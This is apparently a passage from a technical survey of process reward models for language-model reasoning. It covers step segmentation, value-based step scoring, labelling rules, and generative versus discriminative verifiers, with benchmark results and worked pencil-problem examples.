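To produce training examples, the researchers had a small model write 16 solutions to each of 20,000 mathematics problems and kept up to four correct solutions per problem. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, then divided each solution into chunks eight separate times, following the principles. The researchers discarded any version that altered the original text or broke the format. They fine-tuned the small model on the remaining versions so that it would mark chunks as it wrote, then repeated the procedure with a larger model in place of the small one.

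Asking the models to mark their own steps did no visible harm to their reasoning on short mathematical solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 6.0 chunks, down from 9.6 steps under the double-line-break rule, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 6.8, down from 9.9. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 44.2% to 44.7% for the smaller model and stayed at 73.3% for the larger one. Their solutions became 4% to 5% longer.

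The principles don't fix the size of a chunk, because one purpose can contain another. In the pencil solution, the purpose of line 3 is to find how many pencils the pupils take, and the purpose of lines 3 and 4 together is to find how many are left. The instructions therefore allow line 3 to be its own chunk or part of a larger one. In such cases the division depends on the 70B model's own tendencies. The policy learns these tendencies only from correct solutions, but finding errors depends on how the policy divides incorrect ones.

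Xiong and colleagues report results with and without chunking. They trained a step judge based on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a verifier must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. They tried two ways of turning rollouts into labels, either checking whether any rollout succeeds or comparing success rates before and after the step.

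| Label | Training of the judge | Double line breaks | Self-marked chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rollout succeeds | Supervised | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Any rollout succeeds | Reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Ratio of success rates | Supervised | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Ratio of success rates | Reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 36.2 |

Chunking made almost no difference under supervised training but added 3.7 to 5.2 points under reinforcement learning. For both kinds of label, the average gain was larger on the two olympiad-level parts of the benchmark than on the two easier ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that chunking removes uninformative steps, and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive than supervised training to the noise these steps add.

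The difference may instead come from how the judges gave their verdicts. Those trained by reinforcement learning wrote an analysis first, while the supervised ones gave only a label, and a complete chunk may be easier to analyse in writing than half a sentence. The amount of training data also differed, since the chunked data contained 3.46 million labelled steps instead of 5.46 million. But the chunked judges did better with less data, so the extra steps from splitting at double line breaks evidently didn't make up for their lower quality.

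This is the best direct evidence here that step boundaries affect what a verifier learns. It comes from one small model, and the reinforcement learning trained the judge, so it doesn't show what happens when a policy trains against the judge's scores, which is the use DeepSeek doubted. Xiong and colleagues also didn't test thinking models, because of limited resources, though they expect chunking to help most with those models' long traces.

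### Agreement between ways of cutting

Steps would look less arbitrary if different segmenters put boundaries in roughly the same places. Xiong and colleagues had eight segmentations of each solution, enough to measure how consistently the 70B model placed boundaries, but they used them only to produce training examples. Two studies from 2026 compare segmenters on longer traces or outside mathematics.

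*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used 545 traces on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A program that looked for marker words cut each trace into 62.1 steps on average, and GPT-5 Mini, a language model, cut the same traces. The two methods matched on 91.5% of the program's steps. Almost all the other steps were too long, joining text that GPT-5 Mini had separated. The disagreements were unevenly spread, with more than 10% of the steps wrong in about 13% of the traces.

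That is close agreement, but GPT-5 Mini had also helped choose the program's marker words, so the two methods were not independent. The researchers needed a separate list of words for each model whose traces they cut. They didn't test the program on code.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a rule-based program that cuts reasoning traces at line breaks, transition words and sentence ends. They applied it to seven benchmarks that include logic, planning and science. Against traces that people had annotated by hand, the program reached an F1 score of 0.87. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the program's results that are right with the share of the human annotators' results that it finds. A simple rule can therefore come fairly close to human segmentation, although this score doesn't measure how closely two people would agree.

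People seem to agree well on how to classify steps once someone else has set the boundaries. In the *Reasoning Denoiser* study, three people checked a sample of the labels that marked steps as irrelevant, repetitive or useful, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.76. Yoon and colleagues asked two experts whether a step involved reading something from an image or reasoning about it in words, and the experts agreed with a kappa of 0.82. Neither kappa measures agreement on where a step should begin or end.

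### What remains of the objection

These methods are the strongest evidence against the complaint that no procedure can find the boundaries with little computation. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* has a language model mark the boundaries without rewriting the trace, and reports that this requires little generation. Xiong's chunking needs one round of fine-tuning, after which the policy marks its own steps. Labelling those steps takes far more computation, about 14 days on eight high-end A100 processors for the 7-billion-parameter model. At the 16 rollouts per step that Xiong and colleagues used, a trace of 150 steps would need 2,400 rollouts, while a solution of 6 chunks needs 96. DeepSeek's concern about computation therefore applies much more to labelling many small steps than to finding them, and cutting a trace into fewer steps reduces the labelling required.

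The lack of a rule that works across domains remains a problem. Confidence-based cutting needs no written rule and has worked in both mathematics and programming. Xiong's principles would make sense in a legal argument or a medical diagnosis, but they have been tested only on mathematics. Fadeeva and colleagues used a PRM with rule-based steps on science, commonsense and logic questions, and report higher average accuracy than the methods they compared it with. These questions are closer to general reasoning than school arithmetic is, but they all have short answers that a program can check, so they don't cover open-ended writing or advice.

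The new methods do not reveal natural units of reasoning either. Both groups report gains, although Liu's method can end a step in the middle of a formula and Xiong's principles keep the formula with the sentence that introduces it. Even a division that every reader accepted might not match the stages of the model's own computation. Li and colleagues used a model's internal activity to estimate when its answer was settled, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps on average. Conventional units can still be good enough for a PRM, as on the pencil problem.

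There is less evidence on reinforcement learning of the policy itself. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) found that, during such training, segments starting at informative decision points worked better than segments of equal length, even though the equal division used more segments. Finer division gave more precise adjustments but slowed training because it required more computation. So boundary placement can matter in reinforcement learning, the use that DeepSeek doubted, and a developer can improve it without a general definition of a step.

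A policy can also change during training so that a rule for finding step boundaries no longer fits it. In *ExpRL* (2026), the base model usually divided its answers with headings, and the researchers used the heading marks as step boundaries. After training with process rewards, many answers contained one step or none. The researchers attribute this mainly to a limit on answer length, because the number of steps stayed more varied in a run without the limit. But that run also used a different version of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit.

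This problem would remain even with better boundaries, but a different reward might make it less serious. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) shows that if a step's credit is the change in expected success from its start to its end, splitting the step leaves its total credit unchanged.

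## Scoring a step by the change in the chance of success

A developer who rewards changes in the chance of success doesn't need natural boundaries between steps. The developer can cut a trace anywhere, and the policy has some probability of reaching the right answer from the text before the cut. A step is then the text between any two cuts, and its reward is the change in that probability from the first cut to the second. If this works, DeepSeek's complaint that nobody can define a fine-grained step is much weaker.

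### Value and progress

Let $p_0$ be the question alone and $p_i$ the prefix that ends after step $i$. The value of a prefix is

$$V(p_i) = \Pr(\text{the policy reaches the right answer} \mid p_i)$$

Developers estimate it from $M$ rollouts, of which $K_i$ reach the right answer:

$$\hat V(p_i) = \frac{K_i}{M}$$

The reward for step $i$ is its progress, which is the value after the step minus the value before it:

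$$d_i = V(p_i) - V(p_{i-1})$$

When these rewards are added up over a trace of $n$ steps, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i = V(p_n) - V(p_0)$$

A finished trace has a value of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the policy solves a question 60% of the time, the step scores add up to 0.40 for a right answer and −0.60 for a wrong one, whether the trace has 6 steps or 150. A line that only restates the question scores about zero, so adding such lines doesn't raise the total.

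In the pencil solution, the mistake in line 3 might lower the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.05, so line 3 would score −0.55. If lines 2 and 3 were merged, the larger step would also score −0.55, because line 2 leaves the chance of success unchanged.

### Three labelling rules

Xiong and colleagues turn estimated values into good and bad labels and train a judge to predict them, rather than using the differences directly as rewards. They compare three rules for assigning the labels, which differ in how much they take the earlier prefix into account.

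| Rule | A step is good if | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Abs-Q | $\hat V(p_i) > 0$ | none |
| Rel-Ratio | $\hat V(p_i) / \hat V(p_{i-1}) > \gamma$ | $\gamma$ = 0.8 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.7 for the 7-billion one |
| Rel-Effective | $\hat V(p_i) + \alpha\,[\hat W(p_i) - \hat W(p_{i-1})] > 0$ | $\alpha$ = 0.4 for the smaller model, 0.8 for the larger |

Abs-Q is the Math-Shepherd rule, under which one successful rollout is enough to label a step good. In Rel-Effective, $W$ is the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts from the prefix succeeds, so $W = 1-(1-V)^n$. Xiong and colleagues set $n$ to 4 and adapted Rel-Effective from a progress reward that Setlur and colleagues proposed in 2024. The paper by Xiong and colleagues gives the condition for a bad label as a sum equal to zero, but the sum can be negative, so the intended condition is presumably zero or less.

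To motivate the relative rules, they point out that Abs-Q gives the same label to a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% and a step that lowers it from 60% to 55%. But with the settings they chose, the relative rules also label both steps good, since the second step has a ratio of 0.92, well above either threshold. None of the three rules penalizes a small loss of value, and the relative rules add a penalty only for large losses.

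### How a boundary can hide an error

Suppose the policy makes the slip in the pencil problem, giving 30 × 5 as 120 on one line, then checks the product and corrects it to 150 on the next. Let the value be 0.60 before the slip, 0.15 after it and 0.60 again after the correction. The table shows the labels that exact estimates would produce with the smaller model's settings.

| Step | Progress | Abs-Q | Rel-Ratio | Rel-Effective |
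|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slip | −0.45 | good | 0.25, bad | −0.05, bad |
| The correction | +0.45 | good | 4.0, good | 0.80, good |
| Both lines as one step | 0 | good | 1.0, good | 0.60, good |

Both relative rules mark the slip as bad when the two lines are separate steps. If the lines are merged into one step, the labels no longer mark the error, and a judge trained on them learns to rate a passage containing 30 × 5 = 120 as good. Abs-Q marks nothing as bad in either case, because the policy can still recover from the slip.

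The total progress is zero in both cases, as the formula requires, but the boundaries affect which errors the labels reveal and which tokens get the blame. One of Xiong's chunking principles would help here by starting a new chunk when the model turns from solving to checking.

Cutting more finely can also hide an error. Suppose a confused passage lowers the value from 0.60 to 0.36. Scored as one step, it has a ratio of 0.60 and counts as bad. If it is split into three steps that each lose the same proportion, the values are 0.60, 0.51, 0.43 and 0.36. Each ratio is about 0.84, so all three steps count as good. Unlike the sum, a threshold on each step gives results that depend on where the text is cut, so a developer who uses one has to consider the size of the steps again.

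The relative rules produced much better judges in one of Xiong's settings. For 7-billion-parameter judges trained by reinforcement learning, the average ProcessBench score was 53.8 with Abs-Q, 60.5 with Rel-Ratio and 61.9 with Rel-Effective. The smaller judges trained the same way scored between 34.8 and 36.2 under all three rules. Under supervised training, Rel-Ratio did worse than Abs-Q at both sizes (35.7 against 38.9 for the larger judge). These figures don't support the claim by Xiong and colleagues that relative labels consistently yield better judges.

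### Value and correctness

The value of a prefix depends on what the policy does next, so it can't directly measure whether a step is correct. If the policy fixes an error nearly every time, the value hardly falls and none of the three rules marks the step as bad. A correct step can also lower the value if it commits the policy to a method that it usually gets wrong. The same step can get different labels from different policies, because a stronger policy recovers from errors more often.

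One reply is that this doesn't matter in reinforcement learning, because a developer who wants more right answers has reason to reward whatever makes them more likely. That is a fair defence of value as a training signal, but it abandons one of the original aims of process supervision, which was to catch bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

Another reply is that value and correctness usually go together. Xiong's best judge was trained only on labels from rollouts, and it scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, where people labelled the errors. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with right answers and accuracy on solutions with wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by calling everything correct. But at 61.9, the judge still disagrees with the annotators on many solutions.

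In *PACR*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how much each step raised the model's probability of the known answer, instead of using rollouts. GPT-5 then sorted traces with right answers into coherent ones and ones that relied on flawed logic or irrelevant steps. In the coherent traces, a larger share of the steps raised the probability. When GPT-5 compared two steps from the same trace, it also picked the one with the larger gain as more critical more often than chance would predict. These tendencies across many traces, judged by another language model, don't show that a particular step with a positive gain is sound. A lucky guess at the answer would also produce a large gain.

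### Noise and cost

A value estimated from 16 rollouts is imprecise. If the true value is 0.60, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.40 / 16}$, or about 0.12. Suppose a harmless step leaves the value at 0.60, and the developer samples 16 rollouts before it and 16 after. About 23% of the time, the ratio of the two estimates will be 0.8 or lower by chance alone, and Rel-Ratio will mark the step bad. A trace with 6 such steps would get one or two false labels on average, and a trace with 150 would get about 35. The errors in the intermediate estimates cancel when the differences are summed, but not when each step is labeled separately.

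Abs-Q has a different problem with sampling. At a value of 0.15, 4 rollouts all fail about 52% of the time, but 16 rollouts all fail only about 7% of the time. More rollouts give a better estimate of the value but a more lenient label, which fits Math-Shepherd's finding that labels became less accurate as the number of rollouts grew.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM to estimate how far its own score can be trusted. A standard PRM learns to reproduce the ratio $K/N$, where $N$ is the number of rollouts, as if it were the true value. Their model, BetaPRM, predicts a whole distribution over possible values, described by a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$. Training rewards it for giving a high probability to the count of successes that the rollouts produced. The standard deviation of the predicted distribution is

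$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa + 1}}$$

Two steps can therefore both score 0.60 when one score is much more reliable than the other. The standard deviation is 0.20 with a concentration of 5 and 0.05 with a concentration of 95. An extra training term penalises high concentration when the mean disagrees with the observed ratio.

When used to choose the best of 16 answers to mathematical problems with images, BetaPRM beat a standard PRM trained on the same data by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model. Part of that gain may come from BetaPRM's selection rule, which subtracts points for uncertain steps, since the standard PRM had no uncertainty estimates to use. In a second experiment, sampling stopped once one answer was reliably ahead, and otherwise the model wrote new endings from doubtful prefixes. This used up to 33.57% fewer tokens than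 always sampling 16 answers, with higher accuracy.

The reliability estimate helps a developer decide when to trust a score. It doesn't make value a better measure of correctness, and Li and colleagues claim only that BetaPRM preserved the standard PRM's ability to detect wrong steps. The estimate also applies to one prefix at a time, whereas progress is the change in value between two.

Rollouts also take a lot of compute. Xiong's labelling took 14 days for 40,000 problems, nearly three times as long as the roughly 5 days needed to train the 7-billion-parameter judge on the results using the same hardware. The labels also describe only one version of the policy. If reinforcement learning makes the policy better at recovering from slips, the old values become wrong, and a developer has to sample again or accept outdated labels. Using fewer steps reduces the compute needed, but it can also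 hide errors, as the pencil example shows.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

A rollout helps only if a program can check whether it succeeded, which is often impossible outside mathematics and code. Two methods avoid this check by measuring the probability the model assigns to a reference answer.

PACR, the method that Yoon and colleagues propose, defines the reward for a step as the change in the log-probability of the known answer $y^*$:

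$$C_i = \log \pi(y^* \mid p_i) - \log \pi(y^* \mid p_{i-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy. At each boundary, the program appends a phrase that introduces the final answer and computes the probability the policy assigns to $y^*$. This takes one short calculation per step instead of 16 completions. The sum of the changes in this probability also depends only on its values at the start and end of the trace.

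PACR's training signal, however, does depend on where the steps are divided. PACR cuts traces at line breaks and at the ends of sentences. The "sparse" version rewards a trace for the share of its steps that raise the probability, and merging or splitting steps changes that share. In the "dense" version, each step receives the discounted sum of its own gain and all later ones. PACR then rescales these sums across the group of sampled answers by comparing steps at the same position, such as the fifth step of each trace, even though those steps may have nothing else in common.

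Yoon and colleagues added each version to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that rewards only the final answer, and trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the dense version gained 2.5 to 3.0 points and the sparse version 0.7 to 1.4. For two of the three models, at least four fifths of the dense version's gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. All the benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the experiments don't show whether the method works on tasks without such answers, where it would be most useful.

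Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested questions with free-form answers in *P2S*. For each question, they give the policy the correct answer and have it write several chains of reasoning that lead there. The chain that makes the correct answer most probable becomes the reference. A new trace then earns a reward at each step for how much the text so far raises the log-probability of the rest of the reference chain, compared with a masked version of the same text. Only the last step uses the log-probability of the correct answer.

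The method cuts each trace into steps of equal size without trying to follow the reasoning. This is workable partly because no step receives separate credit in training. The method combines the step rewards into one weighted average for the whole trace, with later steps counting for more. It uses this average only when every correctly formatted answer in the group is wrong. If any answer is correct, the policy learns from the outcome alone.

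Zhong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and had three language models judge its answers. On DROP, a reading test that requires simple calculations, average accuracy was 70.70%, against 68.40% for the best competing method. On medical exam questions it was 24.28%, against 22.94%. But accuracy on DROP fell to 66.21% when they picked the reference chain at random and to 67.97% when they weighted all steps equally, both below the 68.40% that the model reached with no process reward.

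These results extend step scoring beyond mathematics, but not to all reasoning. Both tests used questions with objectively correct answers of at most 50 characters. Advice, open-ended writing and many research questions have no single reference answer whose probability could serve as a reward. Developers who score steps by value must define success, even though they no longer have to define a step.

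### Step credit inside outcome rewards

If scoring by value lets developers divide steps wherever is convenient, they might not need a PRM at all, because outcome rewards already contain information about the value of prefixes. Sullivan and Koller prove a version of this for GRPO. When several answers in a group start with the same tokens, ordinary GRPO treats the shared opening as if a PRM had scored it by the average reward of those answers.

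The group of four answers to the pencil problem shows why. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. Suppose the right answer and one wrong answer are identical until line 3, where one gives 150 and the other gives 120. Training pushes each shared token up by 1.73 in one answer and down by 0.58 in the other, which averages to +0.58 per answer. Scoring the shared opening by its estimated value gives the same number. Half the answers with this opening are right, the group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the opening's advantage is (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 0.58.

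The correct multiplication in line 2 therefore gets positive credit overall, even though the wrong answer that contains it is penalized. After the two answers diverge, each gets only its own advantage. Steps begin and end where the sampled answers split, so nobody has to define them.

The proof assumes that the loss averages over all tokens in the group together and that the policy makes only one update per batch of answers. Averaging over the whole group is common in current software, but the original GRPO averages within each answer first, so the equality need not hold there when answers differ in length. The result is also trivial unless answers share an opening. While training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Sullivan and Koller found shared openings in 99.8% of 6,700 groups of six answers and in all 1,100 groups of 36.

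Those percentages count any overlap, even a few opening words. If two answers make the same calculation in different words, they share nothing after the wording first differs, and every later token in an answer gets the same credit. The hidden PRM can also be very noisy, because it may estimate a value from only two answers. Its existence is a reason to doubt that outcome rewards ignore steps altogether, but it doesn't show that they locate errors as well as a trained PRM would.

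The analysis led Sullivan and Koller to a fault in GRPO. A shared opening affects training in proportion to the number of answers that contain it. If three answers share an opening and only one of them succeeds, training can penalize the opening three times, even though the best answer in the group starts with it. To correct this, they divide each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it. The corrected version did better than standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, across two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. For the larger model, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 55.8% in one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% in another.

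More generally, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes needs no more examples than learning from step rewards, up to a polynomial factor in the horizon (the number of steps in a trace). This result assumes no limit on computation. The polynomial factor can still be large. If it were the square of the horizon, a trace of 150 steps could require 22,500 times as many examples.

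The theorem also assumes good data coverage. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes the setting as offline reinforcement learning, where the learner works from a fixed set of traces, with bounded "state-action concentrability". Roughly, this means that if any policy under consideration often reaches a situation and takes a particular step there, that combination must not be rare in the data. This is hard to satisfy for long reasoning traces, since nearly every long prefix in a dataset occurs only once.

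Jia and colleagues also prove that, given a verifier or the ability to run rollouts, any policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal PRM. In this more general sense, a step's advantage is the policy's expected reward after taking it minus the expected reward before, which equals its progress $d_i$. This result gives the value-based reply a firm theoretical basis, but it applies to exact advantages, not estimates from 16 rollouts. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between the two kinds of supervision in practice probably comes from the algorithms' limitations.

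*The Deterministic Horizon* reaches a less favourable result for outcome labels when the aim is to find the wrong step. It claims that, for a chain of $n$ steps, a verifier trained only on final answers needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as one trained with process supervision, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The two results are compatible because $n/\ln n$ grows more slowly than $n$ and so falls within a polynomial factor. The paper recommends process supervision only when a developer can verify that the chain has no redundant steps, and treats outcome supervision as equally efficient otherwise. Long traces from reasoning models may often fail that condition, since many steps in the *Reasoning Denoiser* sample were irrelevant or repetitive.

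## Verifiers that reason before they score a step

Most of the PRMs described so far are discriminative verifiers, which output a score or label without written reasoning. A generative verifier writes an analysis of the step before giving its verdict, two stages that Zheng and colleagues call "think" and "judge". A verifier that can work out what a step does might be able to handle steps that a crude rule has divided badly, which suggests another reply to DeepSeek.

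A verifier can write out its verdict without reasoning first. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three output formats: a yes or no about the final answer, a list of "correct" or "incorrect" verdicts on the steps, and the same list with a written rationale before each verdict. Only the third contains reasoning about the steps. Xiong and colleagues classify bare step verdicts as discriminative because they come with no justification.

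### What the verifier reads and writes

Xiong's judge receives the problem, the reasoning so far and one new chunk. It is instructed to state the chunk's goal, check its logic and calculations against the problem and the earlier reasoning, and then answer "Positive" if the chunk has no mistakes or "Negative" otherwise.

For line 3 of the pencil solution, the judge might write that 30 pupils with 5 pencils each take 150 pencils, but the line gives 120, and then answer "Negative". A discriminative verifier has to reach the same verdict without writing down the correct product.

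This could make exact boundaries matter less. When a rule cuts off a fragment such as "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", a generative verifier can write that the fragment only introduces an equation and contains no error. The instructions to Xiong's judge allow for chunks that contain no calculation. If a rule merges lines 2 and 3 of the pencil solution, the verifier's analysis can mark the first multiplication as right and the second as wrong.

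The verdict still covers the whole step, however. If training uses only the verdict, the correct multiplication shares the blame, whatever the analysis says.

Some steps are also hard to label when the boundaries are clear. In line 4, the subtraction 168 − 120 = 48 is correct, but the 120 comes from the earlier mistake. The judge has to look for errors "based on the problem description and historical context", and that instruction could justify either verdict. The judge can explain this in a written analysis but still has to choose one label.

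### Training the judge

Xiong and colleagues trained their judge with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each chunk, the judge writes four analyses, each ending in a verdict. A verdict gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label from the rollouts, and any other verdict gets 0.

One problem in training was that most labels were positive. Under the rule that accepts any successful rollout, 70.2% of the smaller policy's chunks were labeled positive, so a judge could get most of the reward by always answering "Positive". The researchers therefore discarded positive examples until the two labels were equally common.

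The second problem was that the judge soon became too consistent, especially the 7-billion-parameter version. If all four analyses of a chunk reach the same verdict, they earn the same reward, so none has an advantage and the chunk provides no training signal. Training stalled after about 200 updates. Allowing each update to raise the probability of unlikely tokens by a larger amount reduced the problem.

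The reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge gets the full reward for a correct verdict even if its analysis is mistaken. The judge's own reasoning is therefore trained with an outcome reward, which has the weakness that process supervision was meant to fix.

The judge is also asked about mistakes, but the labels depend on later success, so a judge that correctly identifies a mistake can receive 0 if the policy usually recovers from it.

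### Results on ProcessBench

The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of $a_1$, a verifier's accuracy on solutions with right final answers, and $a_2$, its accuracy on solutions with wrong ones:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2\,a_1 a_2}{a_1 + a_2}$$

A verifier with accuracies of 90% and 30% scores 45, although the ordinary average is 60.

The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9, against 39.7 for a discriminative model trained on labels from the same rule. Written reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because the judge also learned by reinforcement learning, while the discriminative model learned by supervised training. Xiong and colleagues separated these factors in further experiments, using labels based on the ratio of success rates before and after a chunk.

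| Judge | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict, supervised training | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Bare verdict, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Written analysis, supervised training on selected examples | 23.1 | not reported |
| Written analysis, reinforcement learning, unbalanced labels | not reported | 47.9 |
| Written analysis, reinforcement learning, balanced labels | 36.2 | 60.5 |

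Removing the written analysis cut the larger judge's score from 60.5 to 47.9, but lowered the smaller judge's by only 1.9 points. Nearly all of the smaller judge's gain over supervised training came from reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference between the judges to the larger model's stronger reasoning ability, so a written analysis helps only if the model writing it is able to check the step.

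Leaving the labels unbalanced also reduced the larger judge's score to 47.9. That judge got better at recognising correct steps but much worse at finding errors, whereas the judge without written analysis got worse at both.

Because the judge samples its analyses, a developer can also generate several and take the majority verdict. Using eight analyses per step raised the best score from 61.9 to 64.1, a small gain for eight times as much generated text. Xiong and colleagues suggest that voting helps less when judging steps than when solving problems because there are only two possible verdicts.

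### Rejecting and rewriting chunks

The judge can also intervene while a policy is writing. In Xiong and colleagues' search method, the policy writes one chunk and the judge evaluates it. If the judge rejects the chunk, the program deletes it and the policy tries again from the same point, up to five times. The chunk boundaries therefore determine when the judge can intervene and how much text the program discards.

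With the 7-billion-parameter policy and judge, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 73.3% to 79.0%. A discriminative judge trained on the same kind of label reached 76.7%, so more than half of the gain did not require written analysis or reinforcement learning. On 1,000 other problems held out from training, accuracy rose from 41.5% to 47.5%, and the discriminative judge reached 45.8%.

The final solutions were only slightly longer than those the policy wrote alone, at about 653 tokens, but the policy also wrote about 295 tokens that the judge rejected. In total, it wrote 56% more than it did alone. These figures leave out the judge's analyses, one for every chunk and every retry, which could easily be longer than the chunks. Xiong and colleagues don't compare the method with spending the same number of tokens on several solutions and taking the most common answer.

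They also used the judge to choose training data. For each problem, they kept the 7-billion-parameter policy's correct solution with the highest average chunk score, then fine-tuned the policy on the selected solutions. Average accuracy on the two test sets rose from 60.1% to 63.0%. Selecting solutions by their final answers alone gave 60.9%, and using the best discriminative judge gave 61.9%. The judge could therefore pick out better training examples even among solutions that all had the right answer, though its advantage over a discriminative judge was only about one point.

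### Learning from written examples

Other developers train generative verifiers on written examples, without reinforcement learning. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and Logeswaran (2025) took models that already wrote long chains of thought and fine-tuned them to write a long verification covering every step. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, needed only 8,000 step labels, or 1% of PRM800K. On ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter version beat discriminative verifiers trained on about 100 times more data. ThinkPRM also beat them at picking the best of several answers and at guiding a search.

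These results weaken DeepSeek's complaint that human labeling doesn't scale, since a few thousand labels may be enough. They do little to weaken its complaint that steps are hard to define, because the solutions in PRM800K were already divided into steps.

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided double line breaks by beginning each solution with "Step 1:" so that the policy would continue in numbered steps. Controlling the format, much as Lightman and colleagues did, solves the boundary problem for their training data.

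They labelled each step by the ratio of success rates before and after it, using 32 to 128 rollouts per step depending on the problem's difficulty. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model then wrote an analysis of each step and a short Python program to check it. For line 3 of the pencil solution, such a program could multiply 30 by 5 and print 150. The model received the program's output before giving a verdict.

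To remove bad labels, Zhao and colleagues compared the labels from rollouts with a language model's judgments and discarded a whole solution if any of its steps had conflicting labels. This removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 training examples. It also makes the number of steps matter again, because each step is another chance for a conflict. If the two sources had a 90% chance of agreeing on each step, independently of the other steps, 53% of six-step solutions would be kept, compared with 28% of twelve-step solutions and almost no 150-step traces.

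The finished verifier, GenPRM, analyses each step with its own earlier analyses in view. Its score is the probability it gives to the word "Yes" after the analysis, averaged over $N$ separate attempts:

$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \Pr(\text{Yes} \mid \text{problem, steps up to } t, \text{analyses}_j)$$

where $\text{analyses}_j$ includes the output of any code that the verifier ran.

GenPRM, with 7 billion parameters, scored 75.2 on ProcessBench using one attempt per step, while a version trained on the same data without analysis or code scored 60.0. With eight attempts, GenPRM scored 80.5, above the 78.3 of a discriminative PRM with 72 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from reasoning in words. With eight attempts, a version trained only on written analyses scored 78.8, and one trained only on code checks scored 69.6.

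Verifiers can also score well without written reasoning. A discriminative PRM from Alibaba, also with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 344,000 examples and scored 73.5, almost as high as GenPRM with a single attempt. GenPRM's counterpart without written reasoning nearly matched the 61.9 of Xiong's best judge. The quality of the labels and the choice of starting model can therefore matter as much as whether the verifier writes out its reasoning.

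Zhao's results also limit Xiong and colleagues' claim that training on a fixed set of written examples soon stops helping. Xiong's small judge scored just 23.1 when trained this way, but GenPRM also learned from a fixed set and did well. One likely reason is that GenPRM started from models that had already learned long-form reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and was trained on examples written by a much larger model.

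Zhao and colleagues measured token use on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. With a small token budget, it was better to sample more answers and take the most common one. Using GenPRM was better only with a large budget.

GenPRM also served as a critic. The policy revised its solution using the written analyses of the steps GenPRM had marked wrong, and accuracy kept rising over three rounds. Exact step boundaries should matter less here than in most other uses, because the policy can read which part of a long step is wrong. GRPO, by contrast, turns the verdict into a number and applies it to every token in the step.

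### Choosing what to judge outside mathematics

In mathematics, the criteria for scoring a step are at least clear. In other domains, someone has to decide which criteria apply before a verifier can score a step. A sentence in an email or an explanation, for example, might be accurate but irrelevant, or clear but too blunt for its reader.

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling*, have language models make this decision. Their system, DG-PRM, works as follows:

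1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, compares better and worse outputs and writes down criteria that explain the difference.
2. A program removes weak criteria and near-duplicates, and arranges the rest in a tree with broad criteria above specific ones.
3. For each new step, a model selects the criteria that apply and scores the step on each of them.
4. The system prefers one candidate step to another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.
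5. The policy trains on the resulting pairs of better and worse steps.

The fourth rule avoids having to weight the criteria. A step that scores 8 for accuracy and 6 for clarity beats one that scores 7 and 6. Neither can be ranked against a step that scores 6 and 9, which is less accurate but clearer, so the system doesn't use those comparisons.

The system used about 3.7 criteria per step on average. Steps in one set of general science questions mostly needed broad criteria, while steps in chemistry problems mostly needed specific ones. This supports DeepSeek's doubts about general reasoning, because a verifier for many subjects needs different standards as well as different step boundaries.

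Written analysis can even do harm when the verifier lacks suitable criteria. Yin and colleagues trained policies on feedback from prompted language models, using StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps. The 14-billion-parameter policy did worse with feedback from a critic that reasoned first than with feedback from one that gave verdicts directly. They explain that the critic's analysis often lacked a clear direction. DG-PRM did better on StrategyQA, which they credit to giving the verifier explicit criteria at each step.

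DG-PRM also improved error detection in mathematics. On PRMBench, a test with about 6,200 problems and nine kinds of error, it raised DeepSeek-R1's score as a step verifier from 69.5 to 76.5. The score of a much smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 52.6 to 65.2.

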